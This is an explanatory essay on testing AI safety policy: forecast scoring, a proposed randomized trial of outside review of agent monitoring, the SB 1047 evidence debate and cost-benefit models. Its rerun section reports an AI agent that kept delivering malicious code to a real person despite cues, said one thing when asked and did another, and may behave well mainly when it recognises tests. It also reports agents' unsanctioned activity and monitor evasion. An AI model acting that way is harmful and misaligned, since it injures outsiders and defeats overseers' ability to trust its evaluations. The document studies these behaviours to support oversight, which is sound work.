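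The Brier score is a common way to mark such predictions:

Score = (predicted probability − result)²

A prediction's score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so a lower score is better. If a supporter of the audits gives an event a probability of 80% and a critic gives it 30%, and it happens, the supporter scores 0.04 and the critic 0.49. Over dozens of predictions, a large gap between their scores would suggest that one side understands the audits better. Recording the predictions in advance would also stop either side from claiming afterwards that it had expected whatever happened.

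Nobody can check a forecast of what would have happened without the law. If forecasters predict 30 near misses with audits and 50 without, and 30 occur with audits in place, their first prediction was right but their second can't be tested. Predictions are most useful when rival theories disagree about something observable. For example, corrections should cluster after each auditor's report if audits work by finding faults, but more of them should come before the report if audits work mainly by deterrence.

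### Running the same incident again

Researchers can return an AI model to an earlier point and run it again, which they can't do with a factory or a board of directors. Järviniemi and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute did this with the July incident and published the results in October 2026.

During the original test, Mythos 5 worked partly from a summary of its earlier progress, a standard way to continue a task that is too long for a model's memory. The researchers recreated the summary from just before the model submitted the malicious code. They made as many as 16 edits to it, each a hint or statement that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test or that the model was on the real internet. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns. A simulator produced the replies from websites and other tools, so the model could not reach anyone.

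Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 edits. But when the researchers asked it directly, about four edits were enough for it to usually say that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Someone who had only asked the model questions would have expected the edits to stop the attack.

The researchers then added a section to the summary that told the model not to attack, but it still attacked in three of 25 runs. Because the model and the rest of the summary stayed the same, the fall from 100% of runs to 12% is good evidence of the instruction's effect in this situation. But the 95% confidence interval for the 12% rate is about 3% to 31%, so nobody should rely on the instruction alone. Developers would also normally put such a rule in the model's initial instructions, where it might work better or worse.

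A replay is informative only if the simulation is convincing. The researchers left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of these reruns because it so often suspected a simulation. In their separate test with 100 scenarios, it stated in 89% of runs that its tools' replies were fabricated.

In that test, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 0.3% for its successor, Mythos 5.1. Test awareness may explain some or all of the drop, because Anthropic's newer models were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their alignment. Researchers could investigate this by randomly adding or removing clues that a scenario is a test. If a model attacks more often when the clues are gone, its good behaviour depends partly on recognising tests.

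Rerunning the model can test a safeguard, such as an instruction, but not the institution that has to put it in place. The institute's staff had chosen to leave internet access on. The agents' unsanctioned activity began on 25 July, and UK AISI's *Incident Report* says the security team detected unusual data transfers on the 28th. A rerun can't show whether an outside reviewer would have persuaded staff to disconnect the internet, or whether a different monitoring team would have noticed the activity sooner. Researchers also can't repeat the incident with the same staff, who remember it and have since changed their procedures. Instead, they need to compare teams that have outside review with teams that face similar risks at the same time without it.

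### A trial of outside review

The following trial would test whether outside reviewers improve how developers monitor their own AI agents. Charnock and colleagues consider this monitoring one of the most important areas for embedded reviewers to cover. The trial's unit is a deployment, meaning one team's regular use of AI agents for a type of work, such as running experiments or changing software.

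| Part of the trial | Plan |
|---|---|
| Participants | Four developers with 20 internal deployments each |
| Pairing | Within each developer, 10 pairs with similar tasks and permissions |
| Lottery | A coin toss picks one deployment in each pair for early review |
| Months 1–3 | Outside reviewers examine the 40 early deployments and recommend fixes |
| Months 4–6 | Independent assessors stage 25 harmless violations in all 80 deployments |
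| Months 7–9 | Reviewers examine the other 40 deployments |
| Main outcome | Share of staged violations that staff catch and handle correctly within 24 hours |
| Other outcomes | Real near misses, time to correction, changes to agents' permissions |
| Comparison | Early deployment minus later deployment, averaged over the 40 pairs |

In a staged violation, an agent controlled by the assessors might copy a dummy file that it has no permission to open. The assessors know how many violations they staged, so they can't mistake better detection for more incidents. They would vary the violations and keep them secret from the reviewers, who could otherwise recommend fixes for only those violations. A few people at each company would know the plan and could stop it at any time.

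If the difference in detection rates within a pair has a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, the smallest average effect that the trial would detect 80% of the time is:

2.8 × 25 / √40 ≈ 11 percentage points

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96 and 0.84 from the calculation for the ACM code experiment. A single developer with 10 pairs could reliably detect only effects of about 22 points or more, which is the main reason to involve several developers.

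The researchers would register the plan, and how they would interpret each result, before the lottery. Srivastava and Sah likewise argue that organisations should set the standard of evidence for a decision in advance. If the whole 95% confidence interval is above zero, the reviews improved detection. If the whole interval is below 10 points, any benefit is smaller than the minimum the companies agreed would justify the cost. Any other result is inconclusive. Every deployment stays in the group the lottery assigned it to, even if its reviewers arrive late or the developer replaces the model.

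Safety takes priority over the comparison, so all deployments keep their existing checks, and the riskiest ones get a review immediately and stay out of the lottery. If reviewers find a flaw that could cause serious harm, the developer fixes it everywhere at once. Because many teams share the same monitoring software, such fixes would also help deployments still waiting for review, so the trial would tend to understate the benefit of the reviews. The researchers should list every shared fix, since these may be the most valuable result of the reviews.

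A company's response to staged violations is also only an indirect measure of actual harm. A company that catches dummy file copies quickly may still miss an agent that is trying to avoid its monitors. The assessors could make some of the violations evasive, but they can only use evasion methods they know.

### Who would have to agree

The trial needs no new law, but the developers' chief executives, and probably their boards, would have to consent. Charnock and colleagues note that Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft have expressed general support for embedded assessments. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to hosting them, which would bring the number of possible participants to four. However, supporting outside review is a much smaller commitment than agreeing to have where reviewers go first decided at random.

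Each company's head of security would have to authorise the staged violations, and its lawyers would have to decide what the reviewers may see. The logs will contain employees' messages and perhaps customers' data, so the companies would need a legal basis for sharing them. In some European countries, they might also have to consult staff representatives. If university researchers ran the trial, their ethics board would have to approve it.

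The reviewers have to agree to the lottery too. They would normally go first to wherever they expect the worst problems, but in the trial they would have to spend some of their time elsewhere. The trial would also be much more work than anything they have done so far. For the first embedded assessment, in March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks testing some of Anthropic's monitoring systems. At two weeks per deployment, each three-month round of this trial would need about six full-time reviewers.

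Governments could make participation easier. The RAISE Act lets New York's regulator require additional reporting, and the regulator could use that power to collect reports of near misses in a standard form from every large developer. Assigning auditors by lottery would be harder. Developers in Illinois could volunteer to hire whichever qualified auditor the lottery picked, but the legislature would probably have to change the law to make them do so.

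Permission to publish may be the hardest to get. METR had to leave most of its best evidence out of its review of Anthropic, and a developer whose monitors catch only a third of staged violations will not want competitors or attackers to know. The contract should therefore let each company redact how its monitors work but not the trial's overall result, and all parties should sign it before random assignment begins.

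## Deciding before the effect is known

Legislators often have to vote on a measure before anyone has tested it. A public dispute over how much evidence they should wait for arose in 2024, when California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on severe risks from AI, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

### The case for a high standard

The bill covered models that cost over $100 million to train. Developers would have had to test them for the ability to cause catastrophic harm, for example by helping someone create a new pathogen, and take reasonable steps to reduce any danger they found. According to Roll Call (2024), its opponents included Google, the open-source organisation Mozilla and eight of California's Democrats in Congress.

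Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, objected to the bill in a letter published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024). She saw "little scientific evidence" that advanced models would cause mass casualties, but ample evidence of discrimination and misinformation, which the bill largely ignored. It also relied on safety standards that didn't exist yet. Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024) argued more generally in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* that "highly committal" policy should meet a high standard of evidence about the risks, because laws passed without understanding those risks may do more harm than good.

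A rule that achieves nothing can still do harm. Lofgren feared that developers would stop releasing open models if the law held them liable for other people's misuse. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, warned that regulating only the most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. Casado (2024), in *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst*, wanted no new kinds of regulation until researchers understood AI's marginal risk, the risk it adds to that of existing computer systems. He cited backdoors in encryption as a policy that might even weaken security. Casado, a venture capitalist, acknowledged to Fortune (2024) that his work gave him a bias.

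The bill's author, state senator Scott Wiener, replied that lawmakers who waited for completely clear standards would never pass anything (*Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024)). Newsom, who vetoed the bill, agreed that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting.

Much of this debate was about whether AI is dangerous, which is a different question from whether a given rule would make it safer. Evidence of danger has grown since 2024. For instance, OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems in 2026, which makes severe risks harder to dismiss as hypothetical. But the break-in doesn't show that the testing SB 1047 required would have prevented it.

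### Rules that produce evidence

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, call evidence indispensable but argue that demanding too much of it before regulating can make it harder to get. Companies decide what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause. Similarly, *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) found that people who sue over AI systems often lose before trial because they need evidence to get access to the company records that contain it.

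A good safety record can also mislead. Casper and colleagues cite the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. By the same calculation as for clean model releases, nine successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 28% per launch.

Casper and colleagues argue that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. In 1965, a doctor told Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". This history shows that an industry can misuse calls for more evidence, but not that such calls are always wrong. Researchers already had strong evidence against smoking by 1965, while evidence of catastrophic harm from AI was thin in 2024. Casper and colleagues also point out that five of the 17 people who wrote the 2024 paper, including a vice president at Meta, had company ties that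 it didn't disclose. Those ties are a good reason to check the paper's reasoning carefully, but they don't refute it.

The reply distinguishes substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that ignorance can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, though not always a decisive one. But they consider it a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because these produce the missing information.

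They propose 15 goals for such rules. Governments would set up institutes to study AI risks. Developers would register their most capable models, document them, assess their risks and have outsiders assess those risks too. They would also report on security, computing power, shutdown procedures, use after release and serious incidents. Regulators would see these documents in full, and the public would see redacted versions. Courts could compare one developer's documents with another's. The remaining goals are protection for whistleblowers and labels on AI-generated content.

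Making documentation compulsory matters because companies otherwise have a reason to avoid it. Lawyers commonly advise them not to write down dangers, since an engineer's email about a flaw could later lose them a lawsuit.

Casper and colleagues call the risk of requiring some unnecessary paperwork "practically negligible". That is plausible for registering a model, but less so for a full audit like AstraZeneca's, which took 2,000 hours. New York's hiring law shows that a process rule can produce very little evidence, because employers largely decided whether it applied to them and the city kept no archive. A rule meant to produce evidence therefore has to specify what companies must record, who keeps the records and for how long. SB 53, which California passed after the veto, consists mostly of process rules.

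### Where the two sides agree

All 17 people behind the 2024 paper, and three others, wrote about the subject again in *Science* in July 2025. Lead author Rishi Bommasani says in Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025) that they wanted policy to help produce evidence faster, so that a lack of it wouldn't stop governments from acting. They proposed that companies disclose more about how they reduce risks. Governments would encourage companies to let outsiders test models before release, and to publish the results along with how much time and access the testers had. Researchers who test models in good faith would get legal protection.

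This is close to what Casper and colleagues want, and both papers acknowledge that people have used demands for evidence to block regulation. But Casper and colleagues would let governments require outside risk assessments, while the *Science* paper would offer incentives for outside testing. Casper and colleagues also defend thresholds based on computing power for process rules, because the worst result is some needless paperwork. The *Science* paper warns against relying entirely on such thresholds.

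Bommasani also notes that fields differ in what they accept as evidence. Health policy often relies on randomised trials, while economic policy may rely on forecasts. Neither paper says how much evidence would justify a restrictive rule on AI.

One way around this is to agree on the response before the evidence is available. The 2024 paper proposed a blueprint matching possible developments, such as a specific model capability, to policy responses. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, points out that this closely resembles the if-then commitments in safety frameworks. For example, if a model can guide an amateur through making a biological weapon, its developer must have certain safeguards in place. People who disagree about whether models will reach that point can still agree on what should happen if they do, although the approach works only if tests can detect the capability. SB 1047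 would have made developers write such commitments and keep them, so its supporters and some of its critics favoured similar tools.

### How a weak rule can backfire

Even without data, a mathematical model can reveal a way for a rule to fail, though it can't establish that the rule works. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that makes a general-purpose AI system and a firm that adapts it, for instance into a medical tool.

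First, the regulator sets a minimum level of safety for one or both companies. The companies agree how to split the revenue, and the developer then chooses how safe to make its system. Finally, the downstream firm decides how much safety to add. If either company walks away, neither earns anything.

In the simplest version, safety is a single number and revenue rises in proportion to it. Let g be the safety level the developer reaches and s the final level. If the companies split revenue equally and all the model's constants are 1:

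Developer's profit = s/2 − g²

Downstream firm's profit = s/2 − (s − g)²

The squares mean that each extra unit of safety costs more than the last. These formulas give the following results:

| Minimum safety level | Developer reaches | Final safety | Developer's profit | Downstream firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.40 for the downstream firm | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
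| 0.60 for the downstream firm | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 0.50 for the developer, 1 for the downstream firm | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Without a rule, the downstream firm adds 0.25 whatever the developer does, so if the developer did nothing, final safety would be only 0.25 and revenue would halve. Under the weak rule, the downstream firm has to reach 0.40 even if it starts from zero, so the developer can stop spending on safety and lose only a fifth of its revenue, which leaves it slightly better off. The downstream firm does all the safety work for a much smaller profit, and the product is less safe than it was without the rule.

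A stricter minimum for the downstream company raises safety, and minimums for both companies can raise safety and increase both companies' profits. Each company would benefit if both did more, but neither can rely on the other to do so without a rule.

Laufer and colleagues proved that in this simple version there is always some weak rule that backfires, as long as both companies get a share of the revenue. But the effect can be tiny, as in their worked example, where safety falls from 0.50 to 0.49.

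The result depends on customers paying more for safer products. If they didn't, neither firm would invest in safety without a rule, so a weak rule couldn't reduce their investment. The downstream firm must also be able to make up for what the developer leaves out. It might filter out bad medical advice, but it probably couldn't remove a hidden objective from the AI model. The economic model also assumes that everyone can measure safety and that firms obey the rule. It has only one developer, so the downstream firm can't switch to a more careful supplier.

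Researchers could look for this effect by checking whether developers cut their safety testing after a rule for downstream firms comes into force. New York's hiring law would be a poor test, even though its duties fall on employers, because it sets no minimum level of fairness.

### What a study is worth

Suppose a measure costs 2 and averts a loss of 10 if it works. If p is the probability that it works, then:

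Expected gain = 10p − 2

The expected gain from adopting the measure is positive whenever p, the chance that it works, is above 20%. A legislature that puts this chance at 30% should therefore adopt the measure if it has to decide now, even though the measure will probably fail.

A study could improve on this by showing in advance whether the measure works. The last column of the table gives the most a perfect study would be worth.

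| Chance that the measure works | Expected gain without a study | Expected gain with a perfect study | Value of the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 (not adopted) | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 30% | 1.0 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| 90% | 7.0 | 7.2 | 0.2 |

If the measure has a 30% chance of working, for example, the legislature would adopt it only in the 30% of cases where it works, gaining 8 each time, for an average of 2.4. At 90%, the study is worth little because it would rarely change the decision.

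Real studies make mistakes. Suppose the chance is 30%, and a study detects a working measure 80% of the time and wrongly approves a useless one 10% of the time. Its value falls from 1.4 to about 0.8. A small study that detects a working measure only 30% of the time, with 5% false alarms, is worth nothing for this decision. If it finds no effect, the chance that the measure works is still:

(0.3 × 0.7) / (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.95) = 24%

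Because 24% is above the 20% threshold, the legislature should adopt the measure whatever the study finds.

### Reversibility and delay

Studies also take time. Suppose the loss of 10 would build up evenly over ten years, the chance that the measure works is 30%, and a perfect, free study takes two years. The best choice depends on whether the government can escape the cost by ending the measure.

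| Choice | Cost spread over ten years | Whole cost paid at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt now and keep | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Wait for the study | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| Adopt now, drop if the study finds it doesn't work | 2.1 | 1.0 |

Acting while learning is best if the cost stops when the measure ends, but waiting is better if the government has to pay everything at the start, because dropping a useless measure then saves nothing. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open quasi-option value, an idea that *Metis AI* (2026) traces to work by Arrow and Fisher in 1974.

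Harm that comes early or can't be undone instead favours acting sooner. If half the loss would occur during the two-year study, waiting in the second case would bring an expected gain of only 0.9, slightly less than adopting the measure immediately. Climate policy involves the same trade-off. According to *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026), realistic estimates usually favour taxing carbon soon over waiting to learn more, because of irreversibility. For AI, *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) warns that clear evidence of a risk may arrive only once intervening costs more or works less well.

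Sometimes the only way to learn whether a measure works is to try it. A measure with a 10% chance of working isn't worth adopting permanently, but it can be worth trying. If its cost is spread over ten years and a two-year trial would show whether it works, the trial loses 0.2 on average, while the chance to continue is worth 0.64.

Nobody knows these probabilities precisely, but a legislature may not need to. If experts' estimates range from 25% to 60%, all are above the threshold, so the legislature can act without settling which is right.

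### Pilots, expiry dates and reviews

A pilot lets an organisation learn about a measure before fully committing to it. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how companies adopt AI, argues that an organisation learns things about its own situation from a pilot that it wouldn't learn by waiting. The same is true of governments. Gujarat tried its audit reform on 233 plants before extending it to the whole state, and Amsterdam piloted Smart Check and then dropped it. A pilot is much less useful if officials have already promised to go ahead whatever it shows.

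Regulators could apply the same idea to the technology itself. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) analyses a cap on how quickly a company may scale up a technology, which the regulator adjusts as information arrives. In the model, this cap gives the best worst-case guarantee, and the regulator never has a reason to abandon it later. In practice, regulators would need a way to measure scale that developers couldn't easily get around.

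An expiry date makes legislators decide again, but it doesn't give them better evidence. In 1994, the US Congress banned many semi-automatic weapons for ten years and ordered a study of the effects. Because the ban exempted guns people already owned, any effect was slow to appear and hard to measure. Congress let the law expire in 2004. If a study is inconclusive, a law with an expiry date ends unless legislators vote to renew it, even if the law probably does more good than harm.

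Review clauses leave a rule in place while officials look for problems. For example, Canada's requirement to publish impact assessments before launch came out of such a review. A review can fix a rule's wording fairly quickly, but it won't show whether the rule reduces harm unless someone has collected the data.

Temporary rules can also change the behavior they are meant to test. A developer that expects an audit duty to lapse in two years may hire consultants to get through it instead of building a permanent safety team, so a trial period could understate what a lasting rule would achieve. Illinois's audits start in January 2028 at the earliest, so if the law expired at the end of that year, legislators would have at most one round of audits to judge it by. A later expiry date, with a baseline collected during 2027, would let them compare results from before and after the audits began.
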